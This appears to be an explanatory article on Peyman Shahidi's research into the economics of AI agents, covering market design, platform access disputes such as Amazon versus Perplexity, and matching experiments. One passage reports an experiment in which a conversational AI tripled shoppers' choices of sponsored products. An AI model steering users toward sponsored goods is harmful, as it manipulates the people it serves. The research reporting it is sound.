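# Peyman Shahidi: doctoral research at MIT on the economics of AI agents

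## Education, career and collaborators

Peyman Shahidi is a PhD candidate at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He studies labor economics, the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), and market design, the branch of economics that works out rules for markets. Most of his research on AI is in two joint works. *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), which he wrote with Rusak and colleagues, is about what happens to markets when people use software to search, bargain and buy for them. It is a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which he wrote with Demirer, Horton and two others, is about firms that give AI several consecutive steps of a job and have a person check only the last one. It is a working paper, last revised in October 2026.

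### Education and employment

Shahidi has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Iran. He reports in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he ranked in the top 0.05% in Iran's nationwide entrance examination for master's programs in 2018, and similarly in the undergraduate examination five years earlier. It is less certain whether he then earned a master's degree. In April 2024, MIT Sloan's *PhD Students* listed him with an M.A. in economics but named no university. By May 2026, *Information Technology*, a newer MIT Sloan list of the same group, gave only his bachelor's degree.

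He was a pre-doctoral research assistant at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business from 2021 to 2023. Such posts are usually full-time jobs in which graduates work on professors' projects before starting a doctorate. His projects covered industrial organization (the study of competition between firms), market design, household finance, the economics of cryptocurrencies, and market microstructure (how an exchange's rules affect trading).

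He had joined MIT Sloan's Information Technology group by April 2024. In November 2026, his MIT Sloan profile still listed him as a doctoral student advised by the economist John Horton.

### Research on labor supply

Before AI agents became his main subject, Shahidi studied who works more on online platforms when pay changes suddenly, and why.

Shahidi's earliest public project, *Change in Online Taxi Drivers' Labor Supply* (2020), uses data from Tapsi, an Iranian ride-hailing company. It sets out a search model in which a driver chooses between accepting a ride and waiting for a better fare, and it includes the driver's beliefs about how good current prices are. Shahidi planned to estimate how likely an average driver is to accept a ride at different times in a shift, and then to split drivers' response to an outside change in fares into a price effect and an experience effect. The price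 effect is the direct response to a ride's pay. The experience effect, which he at first called learning, comes from drivers revising their idea of what a good fare is.

The difference would matter to a platform because, if drivers are still learning about the new fares, their behavior in the first days after a change is a poor guide to what they will do later. To separate the two, Shahidi proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a sharp cutoff. The 2020 abstract describes the plan but gives no estimates. He wrote another draft in 2023, which he shares only on request.

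The project on the Russian ruble has public findings, but they date from before Shahidi was listed on it. *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace* (Horton, 2021) examined an online labor marketplace where contracts pay in dollars. When the ruble fell sharply in 2014, Russian workers there suddenly earned more rubles per hour.

Hours worked by Russians rose substantially, mainly because people who had not been active on the site began working there (the extensive margin). Russians already active there changed their hours little. Wages also hardly moved, which is more surprising. In bargaining models, worker and employer split the gain from a deal, so a Russian who now gains more from each dollar should accept a lower dollar wage, leaving employers with part of the gain. Horton found little or no sign of that. Employers also did not post more jobs of the kind that suited Russians, so the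 larger supply of labor did not visibly increase demand for it.

The pattern suggests that operators of such a marketplace can add more hours by recruiting new workers than by raising the pay of existing ones. The shock came from outside the marketplace, so it is a fair test of how workers respond to pay, but it is only one currency crisis in one country.

Horton, Shahidi and Anand Shah are now the paper's coauthors. Shah is another MIT Sloan doctoral student who works with Horton. According to his CV, he was at Chicago Booth from June 2021 to May 2023, about the same years as Shahidi. The three have retitled the paper *Remote Work and The Ruble Collapse: A Global Labor Market Equilibrating?*, and the *Journal of Labor Economics* has asked them to revise and resubmit it. Shahidi shares the current draft only on request, so its results may differ somewhat from those of 2021.

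### Ideas behind the work on AI

Shahidi and his co-authors on the Coasean chapter apply two long-standing economic terms, "principal" and "agent", to AI. When a home seller hires a realtor, the seller is the principal and the realtor is the agent. They define an AI agent as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals on behalf of a principal. The principal is whoever deploys the agent, whether a shopper, a firm or the platform where the shopper buys. Their standard example is Deep Research, which Google introduced in December 2024. An economist who uses a search engine to write a paper gets a list of articles and does the thinking alone. Deep Research takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates the results and assembles a report without a person supervising each step.

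The word "Coasean" refers to Ronald Coase, the British economist who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist when a manufacturer could buy every hour of bookkeeping and every machined part from outsiders, agreeing on a new price each time. Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, because somebody has to find out the prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm takes on an employee when directing the work costs less than negotiating a separate deal for each piece of it, and it stops growing when one more activity would be cheaper to buy.

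Human labor makes up much of transaction costs, and Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do a good deal of that work at a very low cost for each additional search or negotiation. The "singularity" in their title is the change in how firms and markets would be organized if those costs collapsed. But AI can also make it cheaper to run things inside a firm, so Coase's account alone is not enough to predict whether firms would shrink or grow.

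Horton presented the chapter at an NBER workshop on September 19, 2025. The slides include a counterpoint from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who wrote an essay about going out to buy envelopes and found the errand itself the enjoyable part. Some people would sometimes pay to keep part of what economists count as a cost of using markets.

Transaction costs also limit which rules market designers can choose. These rules determine who may make offers, what participants have to reveal, and how their preferences turn into an outcome, as in the assignment of pupils to public schools. Some designs that work very well in theory need each participant to rank all the options, but hardly anybody can rank several thousand jobs or apartments. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents could produce such rankings for their principals.

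In the chaining paper, Demirer and colleagues argue that the order of tasks in a job affects what a firm will automate. Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of separate tasks and ask, for each one, whether a machine could replace or help the worker. Researchers who measure how exposed an occupation is to AI typically rate its tasks one by one and combine the ratings. This makes a large question manageable, but it leaves out the order in which people do the tasks and the way firms group them into jobs. Two occupations in which AI can handle five tasks out of ten get the same score, even if the five come in a row in one occupation and are scattered in the other.

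Demirer and colleagues apply Coase's reasoning about the boundary of the firm to the boundary of a job. Passing unfinished work from one worker to another has a cost, much as buying from an outsider does. Broad jobs need fewer hand-offs, but the employer has to pay for a worker with more skills.

A third project on AI, *Generative AI and the Skill Content of Jobs*, is joint work with Soumitra Shukla. Only its title is public.

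### Co-authors

Shahidi wrote the Coasean chapter with Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin and Horton, who has ties to each of the others. Horton advises Shahidi and is one of Rusak's two advisers, and Manning works with Horton's research group. Fradkin was once a postdoctoral fellow at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research center that publishes Horton's work.

Horton studies online labor markets and, more recently, the use of AI in them. With Emma Wiles and Zanele Munyikwa, he found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increases hiring. Another paper with Wiles is among the chapter's sources for the possibility that employers will receive more applications than they can handle once applying takes almost no effort.

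Fradkin is an economist who studies search and matching markets, where participants need to find the right counterpart. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Andrey Fradkin* lists papers on Airbnb's search and matching algorithm, reputation systems and online job search. He worked as a data scientist at Airbnb while finishing his doctorate at Stanford. He is now a tenured associate professor of marketing at Boston University. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Andrey Fradkin*, he is on leave to work on the economics of AI at Amazon.

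Manning, a doctoral student in the same MIT group as Shahidi, does the research closest to the chapter's central subject. Part of his work is on how to design and evaluate AI agents that act for people, and on how their behavior shapes markets and institutions. In the MIT Office of Graduate Education's *Exploring how AI will shape the future of work*, he asks, "How should we design these systems to understand our preferences?" He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Washington University in St. Louis and a master's in public policy from Harvard.

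Rusak is a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, whose other adviser is the computer scientist David Parkes. Rusak's earlier publications include joint work on attacks against ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. That experience is useful for the chapter because its authors worry that sellers will learn to manipulate shopping agents. The chapter's discussion of matching markets draws on *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (2025), a working paper by Rusak, Manning and Horton. The collaborators include researchers who study how platforms match buyers with sellers, or workers with employers, and others who study how software could act for either side.

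Fradkin and Horton are listed by seniority, and all five authors state in a note on the first page that they contributed equally. In the same note, they disclose that Fradkin was then an Amazon employee and that the views in the chapter are not the company's. His employment is relevant because one of the chapter's examples is an outside agent that shops on both Amazon and Walmart, and large retailers have a commercial interest in whether such agents can access their sites.

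Shahidi and Horton wrote the chaining paper with Mert Demirer of MIT, Nicole Immorlica of Yale and Microsoft, and Brendan Lucier of Microsoft, with the five names listed alphabetically. Immorlica and Lucier had already helped write *The Agentic Economy* (2025), about AI agents in markets, which Shahidi and colleagues cite on the possibility that platforms will block outside agents. In December 2025, Shahidi listed the chaining project under a broader title, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*. The first version of the present paper is dated February 22, 2026.

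## Why people would use AI agents, and who would supply them

### Origin and argument of the chapter

Shahidi and his co-authors drafted *The Coasean Singularity* for the NBER workshop of September 2025, and the NBER issued it that year as working paper 34468. The chapter is a conceptual essay that draws on established economics and other people's experiments but presents no new data. Shahidi and his co-authors exclude superintelligence, which they define as AI that knows more than humans in every domain.

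Shahidi and colleagues' central claim is that agents can cheaply do the work people now have to do to use a market. A homeowner who wants five quotes for a new boiler has to find five firms, describe the job five times and compare the answers. Shahidi and colleagues expect an agent to request many quotes at once, book the work and follow up on it. The plumber may charge as much as before, but arranging the job would take less effort. People might then take on jobs they would otherwise consider too much trouble, because an agent can keep trying after repeated failures and watch for a better offer for months.

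### Demand for agents

Economists call demand for something "derived" when people want it only for what it helps them get. Few people would have an agent compare gas grill prices for its own sake, so demand for shopping agents depends on whether they lead to better or easier purchases.

An AI agent may make better decisions than a user who lacks information or attention. People may also adopt an agent that decides only as well as they would, or somewhat worse, because it saves them much of the effort. Suppose an agent picks a grill worth $15 less to the buyer than the one he would have found himself, but saves him two hours. He should still use the agent if those hours are worth more to him than $15 plus the agent's price. Some people will also use agents to hide who they are from the other side of a transaction.

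The chapter offers little evidence that agents improve outcomes. It cites an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job seekers interviewed by AI did better than those interviewed by a human. But that AI worked for the employer. The experiment shows that AI can handle one part of hiring, but not how much applicants would gain from having their own agents.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay human intermediaries, as in real estate, or where large platforms such as Upwork, Zillow and Airbnb help strangers find each other. In these markets the stakes tend to be high, and there are often more possible counterparties than anyone can compare. One side may also know far more than the other. For example, someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who deal in homes every day. An agent that could draw on millions of past transactions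 would narrow that gap in knowledge.

People already use AI heavily for everyday shopping. Modern Retail (2025) cites an estimate by OpenAI's economists of around 50 million shopping-related queries a day, such as requests to recommend a laptop under $1,000. The stakes are lower here, since a poor suggestion does little harm and people still make the purchase themselves. This use is consistent with wanting to save effort, but a count of queries doesn't show whether shopping is ahead of housing or hiring.

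### Learning what people want

To act for someone, an agent has to find out what that person wants and then pursue it faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues treat these two tasks together as the alignment problem. Economists usually study a narrower principal-agent problem, in which they assume the principal's wishes are known and look for a contract that keeps a self-interested agent from shirking.

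An agent may fail to learn what its user wants because people cannot state all their preferences. No one would rank Netflix's entire catalog, for example. The agent can also misinterpret the preferences they do state, by drawing a wrong inference or inventing a detail. Netflix's own recommendation system has a narrower, easier task, since it uses one kind of data and suggests one kind of product. An agent that accepts any request in ordinary language is more flexible, but its user cannot foresee every situation it will encounter.

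The difficulty grows with the number of things a person cares about. A home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent only has to learn how much money the seller would give up to sell a month sooner. A buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, layout, style, the age of the building, price and resale value. Even if each of these nine factors counts separately and at a constant rate, the agent has to learn eight trade-offs, and small errors in several of them can lead it to choose the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the number of dimensions in people's preferences to be a key predictor of adoption. By that reasoning, home sellers would delegate to agents sooner than home buyers.

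They do not test the prediction, but one could do so by comparing the buyer and seller in their example. Both take part in the same sale, so the size of the transaction would be held constant.

The prediction also conflicts somewhat with their list of early markets. The list includes home buying because buyers are inexperienced and would gain a lot from help, but their wishes are among the hardest to convey. The prediction and the list could both be right if buyers delegate only part of the work, with an agent screening hundreds of listings and the buyer choosing among the last few.

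The agent would need to detect when it should ask its user for input, an ability that Shahidi and colleagues call meta-rationality. If it checks every detail, it saves the user little effort, but if it never checks, it may commit the user to something they don't want. It also has to withstand sellers who work out how it chooses and tailor their listings accordingly, much as some websites manipulate search rankings.

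### Types of agent and their prices

Few people will build an agent themselves, so most will depend on firms to supply one. Some of these firms, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. Others, such as Harvey and Sierra, adapt other firms' models. Training a model has a high fixed cost, while most of the cost of running an agent varies with use. If suppliers need their own models to compete, the agent business is likely to become as concentrated as the model business.

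Shahidi and colleagues classify agents by ownership and breadth. A user controls a bring-your-own agent and takes it from site to site. A bowling-shoe agent belongs to the platform where the transaction takes place, like the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Either kind can be a generalist or a specialist.

| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Bring-your-own** | Compares offers across many markets, but platforms may limit its access | Performs better in one field, such as taxes or travel, but has to keep up with each platform's rules |
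| **Bowling-shoe** | Comes built into a phone, app or site and is easy to use, but may favor its owner's products | Performs best on its own platform, but is the hardest to inspect and ties the user most closely to that platform |

A shopper who wants a gas grill might use a bring-your-own agent that runs on an Anthropic model. The shopper gives a budget and a size once, and the agent compares grills at Amazon and Walmart. It can reuse those preferences for the next purchase at any store. But the agent has only the data that each store gives outsiders, the shopper may have to pay for the agent, and a store can slow or block it.

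The same shopper could type the request into Amazon's search bar, where Amazon added an assistant called Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It answers some queries with AI-generated comparisons or suggestions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), it appears by default, so the shopper has nothing to set up. A store's own agent can also use data that outsiders lack, but it may ignore a cheaper grill at Walmart or steer the shopper toward whatever suits the store.

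An outside agent saves the store computing costs and reduces its liability, but the store learns less about its customers, has fewer chances to influence what they buy, and finds it harder to keep them. A store that supplies its own agent avoids these drawbacks, but it has to pay for the computing, and customers may not use the agent if they doubt that it acts in their interest.

The future price of AI agents is uncertain. Human agents often take a percentage of the deal, and they can charge a lot when one side's gain is the other's loss, because the best negotiators are scarce and a large reward makes them try harder. AI agents can be copied for almost nothing and don't need a commission to perform well, which should push prices down. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people will pay for more of it when more is at stake. If extra computing improves a deal by 0.1%,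 it is worth $1,000 on a million-dollar house and $20 on a $20,000 car.

Shahidi and colleagues think the gains from extra computing will eventually shrink. Agents might then be free and carry advertising, as search engines do, or come bundled with phones or delivery services. Suppliers could also offer a limited free version alongside a paid one. ChatGPT already carries advertising, and Adams (2026) reported in *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* that Amazon was testing a service for advertisers there. A company that earns money from advertising has a reason to favor advertisers over users. That weakens the chapter's case that bring-your-own agents will be more faithful to their users, since an agent independent of the store can still depend on someone else who wants to sell things.

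### Access to platforms

A bring-your-own agent can compare stores only if the stores let it in. By September 2025, platforms were trying to keep agents out through lawsuits, stricter terms of service and robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may do on a website. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Shopify, whose software runs online stores and which had set such rules for shopping bots by July 2025. They think platforms might go further and require people to use the agents the platforms prefer, a possibility they take from *The Agentic Economy*, by David Rothschild and nine co-authors.

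Amazon has gone much further. In August 2025 it added six AI-related crawlers, including some from Meta and Google, to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). By late November it had also barred the software that ChatGPT uses to look up live web pages. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that these rules are not legally binding and that bots can ignore them.

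Amazon has therefore also gone to court, mainly against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add products to existing deliveries. It also wrote that Perplexity put customers' data at risk and evaded Amazon's efforts to identify the agent. Amazon sued four days later.

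According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize its assistant, Comet, and block it. Requiring agents to identify themselves gives a platform the means to exclude any agent that complies.

On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court did so because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, soon put the order on hold and overturned it on August 4, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, with the help of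 Perplexity's tool, according to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." On September 10 it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

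The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges limited it to the facts before them and set no broader rule about AI agents or about liability in other legal contexts. Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, and to show shoppers a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions of use they had accepted. The contract claims against Perplexity were still undecided in late September 2026. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

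Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, much like the loss of influence that the chapter predicted for platforms. Perplexity says Amazon resists agents because it wants to show ads and encourage extra purchases. Amazon's security concerns may also be genuine, and it is not possible to tell from the two sides' public statements which motive matters more.

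Amazon's conduct supports the prediction that a powerful platform will try to exclude outside agents. It does not yet support the stronger possibility that people will have to use a platform's own agent, because customers can still browse Amazon themselves. Amazon is also not typical, since Bloomberg Law calls it the world's largest online marketplace. A small store with few visitors might welcome an agent that brings customers.

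Amazon makes exceptions. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was "having conversations" with possible outside partners, according to PPC Land. Amazon was also testing its own feature, Buy For Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites. On September 23, 2026, it began letting independent sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude through an Amazon plugin (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*). That tool helps sellers sell on Amazon, whereas a shopper's agent that compares Amazon's prices with Walmart's could send the sale elsewhere.

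## What AI agents would do to markets

### Search, mistakes and bargaining

One shopper's use of an AI agent barely affects stores, but sellers have to change their prices and products when most shoppers use agents. Shahidi and colleagues first consider how this might happen in markets that keep their current rules.

A shopper who has looked at three gas grills may buy the third because looking at a fourth isn't worth another half hour. Economists call this time and effort a search cost. An agent can compare every grill on sale, so sellers with good or cheap ones would win more customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond by spending more on making what people want and less on persuading them. They also expect more customized products, since the few people who want each one would be easier to find.

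Shahidi and his coauthors think the best case for agents may be in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract. Suppose a customer pays $30 a month for a small plan and usually another $25 in extra charges, when a $40 plan would have covered everything. An agent that read the old bills would switch the customer to the $40 plan, and the phone company would lose $15 a month. If the company raised the price of that plan to make up for the loss, customers who had already chosen well might pay more.

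Agents would also change bargaining. In standard models, people settle partly because they lose something by waiting. An agent uses computing power instead of human time, so it can start early, negotiate with many sellers at once and hold out longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. This would help renters most while landlords still negotiate in person, because a landlord with an agent could wait just as long.

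### Why prices might not converge

If buyers can compare everything, prices for similar goods should move closer together. Many economists predicted this for the early Internet. When goods are identical and every buyer sees every price, a seller who charges more than the cheapest rival loses all its customers, so prices fall toward cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it largely failed to appear online. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that searching may have remained a burden because people's time became more valuable as they grew more productive. Agents would mostly remove that obstacle.

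But better matching can raise prices. Suppose a shopper sees no difference between two desk lamps and would buy the cheaper one. An agent finds that one of them suits the shopper's desk better and is worth $20 more to the shopper. Its seller can now charge almost $20 more than the rival and still make the sale. The shopper gets a better lamp, but most of the gain goes to the seller. Shahidi and colleagues cite earlier research, including Glenn and Sara Ellison's work on used books, which found that lower search costs can increase both prices and the differences between them. They think agents could strengthen this effect.

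Sellers can also make prices hard to compare, for instance by adding fees at checkout, and they may invent more elaborate methods once agents can detect the current ones. If an agent reveals exactly what its user wants, a store can set a price for that user. This may let some people buy who could not afford a uniform price, but the store may also charge more to people who have few alternatives. Agents might therefore withhold information. In their September 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues wrote that protecting consumers here would probably require regulation, but they left that sentence out of the final chapter.

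### Too many applications

Something that helps each user can also make the market worse for everyone. In an invented example, 100 people are looking for work and ten employers have one job each. An application takes an evening to write, so each person applies only to the two jobs they like best. Every employer gets 20 applications and picks one at random, so each applicant has about a 10% chance of getting a job.

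Now one applicant gets an agent that writes applications almost for free, and she applies to all ten jobs. Her chance of at least one offer rises to about 39%. Everyone else has the same reason to get an agent. Once all 100 people apply everywhere, each person's chance falls back to about 10%, but every employer has 100 applications to read instead of 20.

The employers also now learn almost nothing from an application about the applicant's interest. When applying took an evening, they could infer that the applicant preferred this job to at least eight others. Shahidi and colleagues cite press reports from 2025 that employers were already receiving far more applications than before.

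There is good evidence that help with job applications benefits the individual jobseeker. In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, writing assistance raised the probability of being hired by 8% (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025, *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*).

As evidence of the effect on the whole market, Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025). The experiment tested AI help for employers writing job posts, so it is only indirect evidence about mass applications. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft, describes the design. Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, an online labor market randomly divided 181,962 new employers into groups as they began their first job post. It offered one group an AI tool that would draft the post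 from a sentence or two, and about 75% accepted.

Employers who were offered AI help with writing job posts were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. But their posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The changes in posting and hiring almost cancel (1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01), which is why the site had more posts but no more matches.

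Some of the extra posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. The AI drafts were also vaguer. An employer writing alone might specify four years' experience and two programming languages, while the AI would describe an experienced go-getter. In the control group, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one and drew more applicants, who took the length as a sign that the employer was serious. With AI, all posts were about the same length, and the posts employers spent the least time on drew more applicants.

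In the 2024 draft, Wiles and Horton counted 106,565 additional applications to the posts in the AI group, but no additional hires. In the 2025 version, they estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved. That saving was small because employers without AI took about eight minutes to write a post.

Random assignment and the large sample make this strong evidence about that site in 2023. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. A current model could prompt employers for the job's requirements and write a more specific post, but that would not stop people from posting jobs they don't intend to fill.

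Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation closer to the problem raised in the chapter. Customers' agents wrote to service providers, such as contractors. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how many messages providers can handle, so they are not a forecast.

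### Fees and proof of identity

Wiles suggests that employers could pay ten cents or a dollar to use AI for a job post, enough to deter those with no real interest in hiring. Shahidi and colleagues similarly expect some platforms to charge for actions that used to take effort, such as posting on social media. The idea that people should pay for the costs they impose on others goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In the example with 100 applicants, a $5 fee would make people skip jobs they hardly want, but it would be hardest on those who have been out of work longest.

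Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, introduced a similar system called pay-per-crawl that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their sites. An agent that compares every grill may load thousands of pages and buy nothing, while the website pays for the traffic. A fee could also give some sites a reason to admit agents they would otherwise block.

A platform could instead limit each person to, say, five applications a week, but then it has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise, one person can get around the limit by creating many fake identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Requiring a log-in helps only a little, because people can start an agent after logging in and open a new account if the platform bans them. Shahidi and colleagues discuss proof of personhood as an alternative. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises to confirm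 that each account belongs to a different human. Such a system needs very wide adoption to work well. It also would not solve congestion by itself, since all 100 applicants in the example are real people.

### Matching with full rankings

Shahidi and colleagues expect the most consequential change to come from market designs that need every participant's full ranking of the options. Their main example is deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three applicants and three employers rank each other as follows:

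| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Museum | School | Hotel |
| **Ben** | Museum | Hotel | School |
| **Chloe** | School | Museum | Hotel |
| **Museum** | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| **School** | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| **Hotel** | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

1. All three apply to their first choice. The museum provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. The school provisionally keeps Chloe.
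2. Ana applies to the school, which prefers her to Chloe and lets Chloe go.
3. Chloe applies to the museum, which prefers her to Ben and lets Ben go.
4. Ben applies to the hotel, which takes him. Nobody is left without a job, so all the provisional matches become final.

The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Ben would prefer the museum, but the museum prefers Chloe. Applicants also cannot get a better match by lying about their preferences, because they make the proposals.

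All three applicants got their second choice, so the algorithm needed to know more than their first choices. If Ben had listed only the museum, he would have no job and the hotel would have no employee. Few people could rank every job in a large market, so most matching platforms recommend options instead, which can leave many people unmatched.

An agent could produce the ranking from a short description. In their draft, Shahidi and colleagues describe a worker on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The worker likes puzzles and refuses to record audio. From this, an AI could rank testing a word game above rating cereal logos, rank recording audio last, and guess that the worker would also dislike recording video.

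Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested this with 781 Prolific workers. Each wrote a short description of the tasks they liked, then ranked 50 tasks that appeared in random order. Most people sorted their favorites and left much of the list unsorted. Fully sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes at least 39 moves on average, but about 19 would have been enough to produce the rankings people submitted.

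Next, an AI model used each description to score the tasks. It estimated when the worker would be indifferent between doing a task for certain and taking a gamble between their favorite and least favorite tasks. If the worker would accept a 70% chance of the favorite in exchange, the task scored 0.7. Rusak and colleagues then simulated markets of 50 people with either very similar or very different tastes, and assigned tasks in three ways:

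- **Random serial dictatorship:** people choose in random order, according to their own rankings.
- **Hylland-Zeckhauser:** people in effect use equal budgets of artificial money to buy chances at tasks, according to the AI's scores.
- **Single application:** each person applies for one task and may get nothing.

Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks these methods had given them, without knowing which method had produced each one. When tastes differed, about 45% chose the task from the single application and about 35% chose the one from random serial dictatorship. When many people wanted the same tasks, the share choosing the AI-based task rose substantially, but more workers chose the task from random serial dictatorship than any other.

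Rusak and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that people preferred the AI-generated matches under high congestion, since a simple method that used people's own incomplete rankings did better. The comparison also changes both the preference data and the matching method, because the AI's scores were used only with Hylland-Zeckhauser. Still, the study shows that a paragraph of text can give an AI useful information about what someone wants.

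Rusak and colleagues used deferred acceptance, which was not one of the three methods, to match student teams with company projects in an MBA course. The teams ranked 31 projects, and an AI ranked the students for the companies. The teams also left their lists partly unsorted, even though the result decided what they would work on all semester. The exercise did not test whether having an AI rank the projects would have given the teams better ones.

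Agents may learn more about people's preferences from their choices than from their written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI given people's earlier choices matched their later decisions 74% of the time, compared with 71% for an AI given their written instructions. The difference is small, but it supports the chapter's idea that an agent could infer preferences its user never mentioned, such as a home buyer's liking for large windows.

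Annie Liang, whose work Shahidi and colleagues also cite, argues on theoretical grounds that if personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person beats searching through any number of AI copies of people, because the copies' small errors add up. Full rankings from agents may therefore work better for short tasks than for dating.

Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave, because the employer could draw conclusions from the question. If every applicant's agent asked all legally permitted questions, asking about maternity leave would reveal nothing about the applicant.

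### Whether agents resist advertising

Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist advertising that contains no useful information and nudges such as a page layout that steers people to the most profitable option. They also expect platforms to look for ways to influence agents. If agents do resist, websites that rely on advertising may have to charge subscriptions instead.

The chapter offers no experiment showing such resistance. It cites *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Amine Allouah and four co-authors, only to show that agents can already search for products. Allouah and his co-authors built a mock online store and had different AI models shop there. The most common choice differed from model to model, and the agents sometimes concentrated on a few products. This suggests that an agent's purchases depend partly on the model it uses, not only on what its user wants.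 If millions of shoppers relied on the same model, a seller could gain or lose a large part of the market because of how that model tends to choose.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, is an open-source simulation of a market in which both sides use AI. Customers' agents find businesses' agents, negotiate with them and pay them. Researchers can change the market's rules and compare the agents' behavior with what economic theory predicts.

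An agent can also do the persuading. The Commonplace (2026), a weekly research digest, summarizes a large randomized experiment in which a conversational AI tripled the number of sponsored products that shoppers chose. Simple labels did not remove the effect. The experiment tested people's resistance to an AI, so it does not show how well an agent would resist advertising. Still, it gives some indication of the risk when an agent's supplier earns money from advertising.

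### Rothschild's comment

David Rothschild, lead author of *The Agentic Economy*, wrote the published comment on the chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*. He agrees with much of the chapter but thinks its picture of agents is too close to today's markets. He finds it convincing that agents will start with high-stakes purchases as long as they are fitting into existing ways of working. Once businesses redesign their work around agents, he also expects gains from huge numbers of tiny transactions, such as purchases of content priced at less than a cent apiece, which no human would bother to make one at a time.

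Rothschild also doubts that agents clicking through websites made for humans will last, because businesses have reason to block them. He expects people to have their own agents, which would deal directly with businesses' agents. Large platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with each other. That would preserve the platforms' market power and prevent many of the benefits the chapter predicts.

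He argues that researchers should compare agents' performance with that of the people they would replace, not with that of a perfect decision maker. By that standard, an agent that misreads some of its user's wishes may still do well, since people often don't know exactly what they want. He adds that the chapter does not fully explore the difference between an agent that suggests products and one that completes the purchase, where a mistake can cost much more.

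Shahidi and colleagues thank Rothschild for detailed comments but do not answer him explicitly. Their final introduction adds a passage on markets designed for agents from the start, which is close to his argument about redesigned work. But the draft had already described three stages of change much like his, so it is hard to tell how much his comment influenced the revision.

### Liability and welfare

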